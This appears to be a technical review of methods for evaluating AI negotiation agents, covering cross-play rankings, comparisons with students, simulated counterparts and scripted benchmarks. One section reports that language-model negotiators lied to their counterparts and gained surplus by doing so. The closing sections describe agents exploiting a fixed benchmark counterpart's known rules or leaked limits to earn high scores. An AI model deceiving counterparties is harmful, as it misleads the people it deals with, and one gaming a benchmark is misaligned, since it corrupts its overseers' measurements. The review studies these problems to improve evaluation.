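*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a large cross-play test that used scenarios from business-school negotiation courses. The researchers started with 326 language models. To qualify, a model had to walk away in all six runs of a negotiation with no possible deal, and then complete six valid job-offer deals with a copy of itself. Only 20 passed both tests. The researchers then removed some for practical reasons and added newer ones, for a final set of 13.

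These models negotiated in three scenarios. In Service Quote, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate settle terms such as salary, bonus, start date and location. In IP License, an inventor and a firm split a payment between upfront cash and a bonus paid if a regulator approves the invention. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, so both can gain from a larger bonus and less cash.

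Each model negotiated with every other model six times in each role and scenario, for a total of 2,808 negotiations. The researchers then repeated the tournament with extra software that made each model keep private notes on the other side's priorities and plan its next move, which brought the total to 5,616.

They ranked the models by their share of the surplus, using a formula related to Elo ratings:

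log(share / (1 − share)) = own skill − opponent's skill + speaking-order effect + role effect

The formula predicts only the average share. One skill number can describe both an agent's effect on its own share and its effect on its partner's share because the two shares always add up to 1. But this assumes that a model is equally skilled in both roles, which was clearly not true of Qwen in the procurement study.

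Without the extra software, GPT-5 had a skill of 0.222 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 had −0.357. In Service Quote, two equally skilled models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 because one role has an advantage. If speaking order is ignored, GPT-5 should therefore get about 74% of the surplus against ERNIE in the better role and 53% in the worse one. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage, of about five percentage points between equally skilled models across the three scenarios.

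Zhu and colleagues compared their formula with sequential Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the matches. On negotiations not used for fitting, their formula's squared error was 26% lower. Its predictions of the split in a single negotiation were still off by 14 percentage points on average, so it is far better at ranking models than at predicting one deal.

The formula leaves out pairing effects, which are specific to two particular models, and the data could reveal only large ones. Each pair of models met 12 times per scenario, and the splits varied so much that a pairing effect would have to exceed about 7 points in Service Quote or 16 points in Hire Talent to be distinguishable from chance. Most of the models came from two developers, with four from OpenAI and four from xAI, so a model that happened to do well against either developer's models would rank too high.

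### What the PieArena ranking rewards

The models' ranks differed greatly between scenarios. The last column below comes from averaging their three skill scores with equal weight:

| Model | Official rank | Hire Talent | IP License | Service Quote | Rank with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
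| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Grok-3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 10 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| o4-mini-high | 12 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came first in Hire Talent and second in IP License but only eighth overall. The statistical method gives more weight to scenarios with less random variation. The splits in Hire Talent varied most, and the published figures imply that it counts for only about an eighth of the overall score. That weighting makes sense if all three scenarios measure the same skill, but the table suggests that they don't. A company recruiting staff would learn more from the Hire Talent column than from the overall score.

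Many of the official ranks are also too close to separate. GPT-5's lead over Grok-4.1-Fast is slightly smaller than the margin of error, and the models from third to ninth place are all within 0.08 of one another, which is also less than the margin.

The ranking also appears to ignore failed negotiations. The models' shares average about a half, and the average would be lower if failures counted as zero. In the two scenarios with several issues, Grok-3 and GPT-5.2 each took about 50% of the surplus when they made a deal, but Grok-3 closed 93% of its negotiations and GPT-5.2 closed 98%. The combined ranking for these scenarios puts Grok-3 third and GPT-5.2 eighth. If failures counted as zero, GPT-5.2 would be ahead, with an average share of 49% to Grok-3's 46%.

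A negotiator's share of the surplus also doesn't show how large the surplus was. In a separate job-offer scenario, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% of the greatest possible joint surplus, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%. If the maximum is 100 dollars, a negotiator who takes 59% of 80 dollars earns about 47 dollars, while one who takes 52% of 96 dollars earns about 50.

The extra software mostly helped the weaker models. In the scenarios with several issues, it moved ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth place to seventh. GPT-5 stayed first overall.

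### The comparison with students

Zhu and colleagues also recruited students who were finishing an MBA negotiation course. In the separate job-offer scenario, 23 pairs of students averaged 87% of the possible joint surplus. When models negotiated with copies of themselves without the extra software, three of the 13 did significantly better and six did significantly worse.

Students also negotiated with GPT-5 over the price of a small property. In 68 sessions, balanced for who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the extra software, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. The researchers conclude that it outperformed the students, but GPT-5 was always the buyer. In Service Quote, the other price-haggling scenario, the better role took about 62% of the surplus when equal models negotiated. A similar advantage for buyers could explain the whole result. Having students negotiate with each other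 over the same property would have shown whether the buyer's role was easier.

The researchers assigned roles at random for Hire Talent, which makes that comparison fairer. Over 40 balanced sessions, students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 with the extra software took 46.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation, so GPT-5 was at least competitive with well-prepared people.

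### Lies that earn money

PieArena's agents could also mislead each other and gain from it. Language-model judges counted the false statements in each conversation. In deals covering several issues, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Lying was more common in price haggling, where claims about costs or rival quotes are harder to check. For example, o4-mini-high told 0.47 lies per message in price haggling, compared with 0.06 in the other scenarios.

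The comparison adjusts for which models were negotiating, but it can't prove that the lies caused the gains, since an agent may lie more when it is already in a stronger position. Still, TERMS-Bench couldn't have detected this pattern, because its counterpart's decisions don't depend on what the agent writes.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

The Yale analysis in Newsroom America's December report is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which appeared in April 2026. Its lead author is the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann, and its numbers of models and negotiations match those in the report. It is separate from PieArena, although both projects come largely from Yale.

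In the study, five models bargained over the price of a single item in a round-robin. They made binding offers through a separate channel from their messages, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether a price in a message was an offer. The most successful model, which opened aggressively and then made measured concessions, captured the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures.

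This finding is useful because one might expect a tough negotiator to get better prices but fewer deals. However, it comes from only five agents, which differ in many ways besides toughness. To test the effect of toughness itself, the researchers would have to vary only how tough one model is instructed to be.

### Prompts and trading floors

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested instructions on a large scale by running the MIT competition described at the start. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which met in a round-robin with scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. MIT Sloan traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments of programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma around 1980. The winning program, Tit for Tat, never outscored the opponent it was playing.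 It won because it did reasonably well with almost everyone, which a single match could not have shown.

The success of warm agents in the MIT competition doesn't necessarily conflict with the Yale result. The Yale study's weakest buyer did badly because it conceded quickly, and an agent can write friendly messages while conceding little on price.

In the book market of Anthropic's Project Swap, an agent's result depended on everyone else's trades as well as its own. Before trading began, each employee had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. The agents traded well but had too little information about their owners' tastes, so an agent could bargain well and still get the wrong book. Agents and their owners agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

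The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the agents' results more than the instructions did. That comparison depends on how different the models and instructions were, so more extreme instructions might have had a larger effect.

### A market with rivals

The freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues added competition between agents on the same side. Nine negotiating programs played both shippers and carriers. Some followed hand-written rules, some searched for or calculated the best offer, and some had been trained on examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. None of them learned during the tournament.

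Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, so each round had 81 negotiations. A matching procedure then assigned each shipper at most one carrier. Shippers preferred the lowest agreed price and carriers preferred the highest, so a carrier could agree on a price with a shipper and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

The researchers ran 400 rounds with all nine programs on both sides. For each kind of scarcity, they ran another 432 rounds with two programs missing from one side. They rotated through all 36 possible pairs of missing programs, so no program's overall result depended on a single set of rivals.

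No program came first in every condition. Two of the strongest carriers, an optimiser called OPT2 and a program called ML2 trained to imitate it, ranked seventh and eighth as shippers in the balanced market, but most of the differences between shippers were not significant.

The carrier whose match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce had been trained by reinforcement learning on isolated negotiations. That training rewarded it for agreeing on a good price and never exposed it to losing an agreed deal to a rival. The match rate alone exaggerates how badly it did, because its average margin fell proportionally less, from about 90 dollars per round to 41, which still put it fifth of nine. When it found a match, it earned about 250 dollars, compared with 145 in the balanced market. The simplest rule-based carrier found a match 94% of the time but lost an average of 62 dollars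 per round.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models. Each model competed against OPT2, ML2 and the simplest rule-based program on its own side of the market. All of them negotiated with the same four programs on the other side, so the setup was closer to a test against fixed counterparts than to cross-play. Each model played 40 rounds as a shipper and 40 as a carrier.

The language models earned significantly less than OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly more in none. They lost ten comparisons against the simplest program and won four. Two of those wins came largely from failing to make deals, because a carrier without a match scores zero and the simple program was losing money.

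The nine models were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. All are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers tried only one prompt. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters made the highest average profit of any shipper, although its lead wasn't statistically significant. The study is good evidence that small language models lose to well-designed bargaining programs, but weak evidence about today's strongest models.

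### A yardstick that moves

The best argument for cross-play is that the test gets harder as the agents improve. Against a script with a known weakness, every good agent may eventually score near the maximum. Cross-play also gives an agent credit for adapting to an opponent that is adapting to it.

Cross-play can't measure progress by itself, because if every model improved equally at bargaining, their shares of the surplus wouldn't change. Zhu and colleagues set the skill of Gemini-2.5-Flash to zero and measured the others relative to it, but this allows comparisons over time only while that model remains available. Adding a fourteenth model to PieArena would take 468 new negotiations, or twice that with the extra software, and all 13 older models would have to be available.

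Failures are also harder to explain. When two language models don't reach a deal, the evaluator knows both sides' limits but not what either would have accepted next. Even simple programs can be puzzling. In the freight market, a second program trained by reinforcement learning found plenty of matches but earned very little as a shipper. In one negotiation that the researchers traced, it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. They attributed the problem to an input that had stayed constant throughout the program's training, but a language model would have no such input to check.

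Rankings from interacting agents can also be fragile. Sahar Abdelnabi and others built a set of multi-agent negotiation games with adjustable difficulty and found a large gap between generations of models. According to de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, a 2026 reproduction by Jorge Carrasco Pollo and others found that ranking models on these games is less objective than it first appears.

Organisers could make scores easier to compare between tournaments by including the same few scripted negotiators in each one. Nobody can withdraw a script whose code is public, so a model from 2026 and one from 2028 could both face it even if they never met. If the newer model earned ten points more against all of the scripts, it would have made progress, but only against those scripts. Organisers would still need to have the two models negotiate to find out whether the newer one would also earn more against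 the older one, because that depends on the pairing effect.

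## Testing against people, and testing the simulation against them

Many negotiation agents will bargain with people, who behave in ways that no script or frozen model reliably reproduces. People can change their minds after hearing a good argument, take offense at a low bid, or accept a poor price because they are tired of haggling. They also raise unplanned matters, such as who will deliver the bicycle. People are therefore the most relevant counterparts for many agents, but also the hardest to use in a fair comparison.

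### Refusing money

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students in Osaka bargained over 100 points, worth 40 yen each, with another student or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Player 1 makes an offer. If Player 2 refuses it, Player 2 makes a counter-offer, and if Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a last offer. Each refusal multiplies the value of Player 1's points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4.

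Students offered other students 41.7 points on average, whereas two players who cared only about money would settle at once, with 16 points for Player 2. In the last stage, Player 1 could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 by then. In the middle stage, Player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points to Player 1 and would keep 40, worth 16.

Students refused 15 of the 130 opening offers they got from other students. In 11 of those 15 refusals, the student's counter-offer would have earned them less, after the reduction for delay, than the offer they had refused. For example, someone who turns down 35 points and then asks for 75 would get only 30.

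GPT-5.4 was a gentler opponent than the students. When it refused an opening offer, it offered its partner 58 points on average, while students offered each other 27. Among pairs whose opening offer failed, 11 of 15 student pairs never reached a deal, compared with 5 of 38 pairs of a student and GPT-5.4. The samples are small, but they suggest that a tester who used only GPT-5.4 would rarely see a refusal lead to no deal.

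The counterpart in TERMS-Bench also refuses good offers, but it does so at random, and fairness doesn't affect the odds. The students could see exactly how the points were divided, but in the bicycle sale neither side knows the other's gain, so resentment would more likely come from an insulting bid.

### Why scores against people are hard to compare

Cost is the most obvious problem. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 Americans earned an average of $12.24 each for two games. At that rate, repeating the 23,400 negotiations in TERMS-Bench with people would cost about $143,000 in pay alone. Each revision of an agent also needs a new group of people, as *Automated agents that proficiently negotiate with people* points out.

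Having each person bargain several times is cheaper, but it adds less information than the number of negotiations suggests:

effective number = observations / [1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*]

Here *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. Each student in Osaka made about five opening offers. If *r* were 0.5, the 130 offers in each condition would carry as much information as 43 independent ones. Fu and colleagues treat all 130 as independent in their basic test, so it overstates how certain the results are.

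People also learn. Over ten rounds, the students' opening offers fell and they accepted unequal offers more often. They would have been easier for an agent to satisfy in round ten than in round one.

Studies also use different kinds of participants. The Osaka students were mostly engineers and scientists, while PieArena used MBA students who had just taken a negotiation course, so scores from the two groups aren't comparable.

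People treat an opponent differently if they think it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, told 2,234 people that some of their opponents were AI, although every player was human. Three players divided 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal. In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labeled human. Describing the AI as a delegate for a person barely changed the gap.

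In Osaka, students offered 38.2 points to GPT-5.4, which was 3.5 fewer than they offered each other. That difference could partly reflect how GPT-5.4 had played in earlier rounds, but the label experiment rules out this explanation because it involved no AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that fairness and trust fell when people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure. Testers can keep comparisons between agents fair by giving every agent the same label, but a comparison between an agent labeled as AI and a human negotiator would still include the penalty for being a machine.

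### A fair test with real stakes

A sound study assigns each person to an agent at random. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives a simple example of such arrangements, though its participants bargained with other people. The recruitment platform Prolific randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. Everyone earned $3 for taking part, and those who made a deal could earn up to $3 more depending on its terms.

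The stakes probably don't need to be large. Zhu and colleagues, who offered their students a $200 lottery prize and course credit, cite a review of 74 experiments that found that pay had no substantial effect on average bargaining behaviour.

To compare two agents in the bicycle sale, a tester could assign each person at random to one agent and one role, use the same list of price limits for both agents, and pay people according to their surplus. One negotiation per person would avoid learning between rounds. If individual scores have a spread of 0.25, as they do in TERMS-Bench, the number of people needed per agent to detect a gap four times in five is:

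*n* = 2 · 2.8² · 0.25² / gap²

Detecting a gap of 0.05 between two agents takes 392 people per agent, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 2,450. Human tests can therefore distinguish a strong agent from a weak one at reasonable cost, but not two agents with adjacent ranks on a leaderboard.

### How people and models concede

*LLM Rationalis?*, by Cheril Shah and others (December 2025), compared how people and language models bargained over the same house sale. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The human records came from a 2023 experiment. Four small OpenAI models then played both sides, 100 times each.

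The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* · tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The curve starts flat, becomes steep and flattens again. The centre of the offers is *d*, and *b* is half the distance they can cover. The speed is *a*, and *c* shifts the steep part earlier or later. That steep part lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns, from which the researchers compute a "rigidity" score:

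rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| · number of turns)

The name is slightly misleading, since a buyer who gives everything away in one jump also scores near 1. Converting the published scores back into turns makes them easier to read:

| Who bargained | Median price | Length of a typical negotiation | Buyer's main concession | Seller's main concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | 5.6 turns | 2.0 turns | 1.6 turns |
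| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 5.0 turns | 5.0 turns | 2.1 turns |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 6.2 turns | 3.8 turns | 2.4 turns |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 5.3 turns | 4.1 turns | 1.4 turns |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 5.8 turns | 5.2 turns | 2.6 turns |

People split the difference and made most of their concessions in a short burst. The model buyers spread their concessions over most of the negotiation, while the model sellers timed theirs much as people did. Two of the models typically sold at the seller's limit, leaving the seller no gain. People still settled at $230,000 when they could exchange only numbers, so conversation doesn't explain their even split.

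The paper also reports that people "anchor" near the middle of the zone, at $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, while model buyers anchor at $225,000. These figures are values of *d*, which the paper describes once as the first offer and once as the centre of the offers. The second reading makes more sense, because buyers wouldn't normally open above sellers. People may therefore have opened far apart and met in the middle.

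The low model prices may partly reflect the $225,000 target in the buyers' prompts. A negotiation of five or six turns also provides very few offers for fitting a curve with four parameters. The comparison is useful evidence that these models were poor stand-ins for people in this sale, but all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Fitting a script to human records

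Designers could instead base a script's numbers on human behaviour. Records from eBay's Best Offer system show buyers proposing prices and sellers accepting, refusing or countering them. The CraigslistBargain dataset, which He and colleagues collected, contains conversations between people playing buyers and sellers of items advertised on Craigslist.

The designer would turn each reply into a row of data with the offer, the earlier offers, the round and what the seller did. A logistic regression on these rows estimates the weights in the acceptance rule, and a second regression estimates how far the seller moves after a refusal. The leftover variation provides the random noise. The designer should set some negotiations aside and check the finished script against them.

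Suppose sellers accept 10% of bids at their limit and 50% of bids that exceed it by a tenth of the price range. The log odds of acceptance rise from −2.2 to 0, so the weight on favourability is 2.2/0.1, or 22. TERMS-Bench uses a weight of 6. In the earlier bicycle calculation, a weight around 20 made it worthwhile to leave the seller some profit.

Real records are harder to use. eBay can record a seller's offers, but not the lowest price the seller would have accepted, so the designer has to estimate it. Buyers may also bid low mainly on items that have been on sale for weeks, which would make low bids look more effective than they are. The traders in CraigslistBargain were playing roles and didn't own the goods.

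Averaging can also produce a price that no seller asked. If half the sellers drop from 560 to 450 dollars in round three and the other half do so in round seven, the average price in round five is 505 dollars. Fitting several types of seller and drawing one at random for each negotiation would preserve the sudden drops.

Even a script that matches the records well can react wrongly to a new kind of buyer. For example, sellers might accept an opening bid of 410 in 10% of cases. This could be because every seller has a 10% chance of accepting each time, or because one seller in ten always accepts and the rest never do. Both rules fit the opening bids equally well, but an agent that bids 410 ten times gets a deal 65% of the time under the first rule and 10% under the second. If the people in the records rarely repeated a bid, the designer can't tell from the data which rule is right, and an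 AI agent may be more willing to repeat one.

### Two studies from outside negotiation

The most thorough tests of simulated people come from other fields. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 airline and retail customer service tasks. They then ran the same tasks and the same agent with 31 language-model customers.

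Their index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures, four of which describe how the customer behaves. To compare how often people and simulators do something, they use:

similarity = 100 · 2 · (the smaller rate) / (the sum of both rates)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity score of 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with one another.

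Most general-purpose simulators also made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered more information and complained less. In a small test of 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had observed. Some traits moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

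Like the customer study by Seshadri and colleagues, the main experiment used one agent, so it can't show whether simulated people change a ranking.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, asked whether the tests designers use to check simulators would detect a bad one. Their simulated users worked with agents to build things such as web apps and games, following records of real sessions. The researchers planted ten defects, for example by telling some simulated users to approve broken work and giving others a different goal, a different language or a bias towards one agent. They compared each defective simulation with a normal one based on the same session.

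Of four existing test suites, two caught six defects each, one caught five, and the one from the Sim2Real study caught none. All four missed favouritism towards one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Missing such bias would be a serious failure in a negotiation benchmark, where a simulated seller biased towards one model's style could decide the winner.

The researchers' own suite caught all ten defects, but they chose the defects and designed the suite, so a test by another team would be more convincing. The suite also had trouble with simulated users who quit too early. Normal simulated users talked for longer than real people, so ending their conversations early brought the averages closer to human behaviour and raised the score for matching the population.

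### Three ways to be realistic

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues separate three standards. A simulator can rank agents as real users would, match the behaviour of a whole population, or stay faithful to the individual it represents. They scored six simulators from 0 to 100 on each:

| Simulator | Ranks agents as people do | Matches the population | Matches individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
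| User profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| User profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best on all three measures. SimulatorArena ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way real users did, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator, which resembled people more closely on the other two measures.

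How a simulator should match real people depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone rehearsing for a meeting with a particular supplier needs a simulator that behaves like that supplier. A company forecasting its profit needs one that matches its suppliers as a group, including how many of them are stubborn. A company choosing between two agents only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, so it doesn't matter if both scores are 10 points too high.

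A diagnostic script may need none of these. Zhang and colleagues present theirs as an instrument, and an instrument needn't be lifelike. An eye chart measures eyesight well without resembling what people normally read. GPT-4o-mini earned no more after learning the seller's exact limit than it had before, which is a real weakness no matter how artificial the seller was.

The defence is weaker for diagnoses that depend on what the counterpart's behaviour means. In TERMS-Bench, friendly language usually comes from sellers who concede more. If friendly real sellers concede no more than others, an agent that ignores their tone is bargaining sensibly, but the benchmark would score this as a failure to use information.

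The defence also doesn't cover the claim that the top-ranked agent will do best with people. That claim needs evidence that agents that do better against the script also do better with people, just as an eye chart is useful for licensing drivers only if people who fail it drive worse. The version with Amazon prices can't provide that evidence because it kept the same counterpart.

### Do scripted scores predict results with people?

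No published study appears to compare language-model negotiators' scores against a scripted counterpart with their results against people, and the closest evidence predates these models.

Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, asked students to write more than 50 negotiating programs. They then tested expert-built negotiators against these scripts and against people, with more than 300 human participants overall. Two of the expert programs, KBAgent and QOAgent, negotiated a job contract and a tobacco treaty between England and Zimbabwe. Their average scores were:

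| Role | Against scripts: KBAgent / QOAgent | Against people: KBAgent / QOAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | 437.7 / 466.1 | 472.8 / 417.4 |
| Job candidate | 415.8 / 396.8 | 482.7 / 397.8 |
| England | 720.0 / 663.4 | 620.5 / 384.9 |
| Zimbabwe | −14.5 / −36.5 | 181.8 / 35.3 |

The scripts ranked the two programs correctly in three of the four roles. Random guessing would get at least three right 31% of the time. The gaps between the programs also differed greatly. Playing England, KBAgent outscored the other program by 57 points against the scripts and by 236 against people. Lin and colleagues therefore claim that scripts can indicate which negotiator is better, but not by how much.

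The researchers also checked whether each expert program did better than an ordinary negotiator in the same role. Tests against the scripts and tests against people gave the same answer in 10 of 11 comparisons, including those for a third program that played a trading game. However, the expert programs usually did better, so someone who always predicted that result would have been right in nine of the 11.

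Many different people wrote the student scripts, which is an advantage that TERMS-Bench lacks. But scripts of this kind don't always resemble people. In *Evaluating the applicability of peer-designed agents in mechanisms evaluation*, Elmalech and Sarne (2012) compared 31 such scripts with 150 people in an online shopping task and found that the similarity varied from one setting to another.

A modern version of this study could repeat only some of the scripted negotiations with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The study should include more than a handful of agents, since with only six, even a rank correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance. It should also report the result without GPT-4o-mini, which would rank last on almost any test.

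The simulated scores can make the human sample go further. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a method that combines human observations with a language model's predictions without treating the two as interchangeable. A scripted counterpart could supply the predictions instead. In a simple form:

estimated score with people = average score with the script + average of (score with a person − score with the script)

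The last average uses only the scenarios that people also played. If an agent averages 0.66 against the script and scores 0.08 lower with people in those scenarios, its estimated score with people is 0.58. When the two kinds of score have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, 100 human negotiations give an estimate about as precise as 250 would without the script. At a correlation of 0.5 the gain disappears, and below that, averaging the human scores alone is more precise.

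## When agents learn or exploit the fixed counterpart

Even if a script's scores predict results with people today, they may stop doing so once developers train agents against it. The script never adapts, so an agent that learns a weakness in its rules can keep exploiting it and get a high score without being good at bargaining.

### Inference and inside knowledge

A buyer that sees a seller's concessions shrink from 50 dollars to 20 may conclude that the seller is near its limit. The test should reward this inference, because the evidence comes from the negotiation and the same reasoning would help with many other sellers. But a buyer is using knowledge of the test if it repeats a low bid because it knows that the simulated seller makes a new random decision each round.

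Agents can't arrive knowing nothing, and some of what they bring is fair. Knowing that people tend to concede near a deadline is useful in real negotiations too. To find out how much of a score depends on one program's rules, a tester can move the agent to a counterpart with different rules. The new counterpart may be harder for everyone, so the tester also needs a reference agent that can't have learned the old rules, such as a model trained before their publication:

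inside knowledge = agent's drop in score − reference agent's drop in score

If the agent's score falls from 0.75 to 0.60 against a new counterpart and the reference agent's falls from 0.65 to 0.58, about 0.08 of the agent's old score probably came from knowing the old counterpart's rules. This estimate is rough because the new counterpart may also suit one agent's style better than the other's.

Agents can acquire knowledge of the fixed counterpart without anyone cheating. The TERMS-Bench formulas have been public since May 2026, so later models may have been trained on them. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the best score is also fitting the agent to the counterpart, even if nobody has read the formulas.

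The models in the original test don't seem to have adapted much to their counterparts. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into five bargaining styles, such as "anchor-and-hold" for agents that open high and concede little. No model changed style across the six counterpart families, and differences between models were two to eight times as large as a single model's differences across families. The models' scores therefore probably reflect how well a stable style suited the rules, though training could change that.

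### Holding firm just above the limit

This calculation uses the paper's published formulas and default settings but doesn't appear in the paper. The bicycle seller has a limit of 400 dollars and an urgency of 0.5, and the price range is 1,000 dollars. The buyer knows the limit and bids 410 dollars, which exceeds it by 10 dollars, or 1% of the range. In round six of ten, the buyer has made no recent concession, and it repeats the same bid until the end.

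The seller never leaves over a bid it could accept, so the only risk is five refusals in a row. For a neutral seller, that risk is 0.47 × 0.44 × 0.41 × 0.39 × 0.36, or 1.2%. An aggressive seller penalises the buyer's rigidity, but under the type-instrumental preset this helps it very little:

| | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral: accepts in this round | 53% | 56% | 59% | 61% | 64% |
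| Neutral: has accepted by now | 53% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 98.8% |
| Aggressive: accepts in this round | 40% | 43% | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Aggressive: has accepted by now | 40% | 66% | 82% | 91% | 95.5% |

If the buyer's own limit is 600, each deal earns it 95% of the zone of possible agreement. Even an aggressive seller from the Adversarial family, which penalises rigidity most, would accept 83% of the time. The buyer would average 79% of the zone, more than the best model achieved in the main test. The buyer hardly needs the ten-dollar margin, because a neutral seller would have a 98.6% chance of accepting a repeated bid of exactly 400.

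The buyer needs to know the seller's limit, but it doesn't need persuasion, timing or judgement about the seller's character. GPT-5 gained little from the formulas alone and far more from learning the limit. Leaking the sellers' limits would therefore damage the evaluation far more than publishing the rules, at least with an agent that has only read the rules and hasn't practised against them.

Practice could be more effective because the counterpart's prices are easy to anticipate. Zhang and colleagues compared the counterpart's average price across 13 agents, in feasible negotiations where the agent was the seller and opened. The spread between agents was only 0.80 in round two and 1.35 in round three, on a price range of 100. They present this as evidence that every agent faced the same behaviour. An agent can therefore also learn roughly what prices to expect, almost regardless of what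 it does in the first few rounds.

### A simple strategy that did too well

The automated negotiation contest had a related problem. Its entrants had developed elaborate ways to model their opponents, but *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (de Jonge, 2022) introduced MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers"), a strategy that used none of these methods.

MiCRO lists every possible offer from best to worst for itself. It then follows these rules:

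- If it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent, it proposes the next one on the list.
- Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
- It accepts any offer at least as good for it as the lowest it is currently willing to make.
- It never goes below its reservation value.

Suppose that prices for the bicycle run from 300 to 700 dollars in steps of 20. A MiCRO seller asks 700, then 680, and keeps lowering its price only while the buyer keeps making new bids. A MiCRO buyer raises its bids from 300 in the same way, so the two meet at around 500. If a buyer just repeats 410, the seller keeps repeating its two highest asks.

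MiCRO has no settings to tune and needs only a ranking of its own offers, without knowing how much better one is than another. It succeeded against the contest's leading entrants, which led de Jonge to conclude that the test scenarios might be too simple to reveal the benefits of opponent modelling. In these "linear" scenarios, an agent's score for a deal is a weighted sum of its scores on each issue, so the outcome on one issue doesn't change the value of another.

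MiCRO's record in the contest was less consistent. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that it came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. In a later analysis of the 2022 entrants, it formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant would gain by switching to another of the tested strategies. The two results can differ because an average score depends on which opponents enter, while the equilibrium analysis identifies which strategies would remain in use if participants could choose freely.

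Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to three-party negotiations. In this version, it makes a new offer only if each opponent has made or accepted at least as many offers as it has. They tested it in ten scenarios against the contest winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO averaged 81.4 out of 100, ahead of AgreeableAgent2018 at 80.5, PonPoko at 79.6 and Atlas3 at 75.8. The lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance.

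Which agent scored best also depended on the opponents. Against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, PonPoko earned 91.8 and MiCRO 86.1. Against two copies of MiCRO, PonPoko earned only 61.5, while a third MiCRO earned 83.7. A developer who tested only against AgreeableAgent2018 would have chosen PonPoko and missed its weakness against MiCRO.

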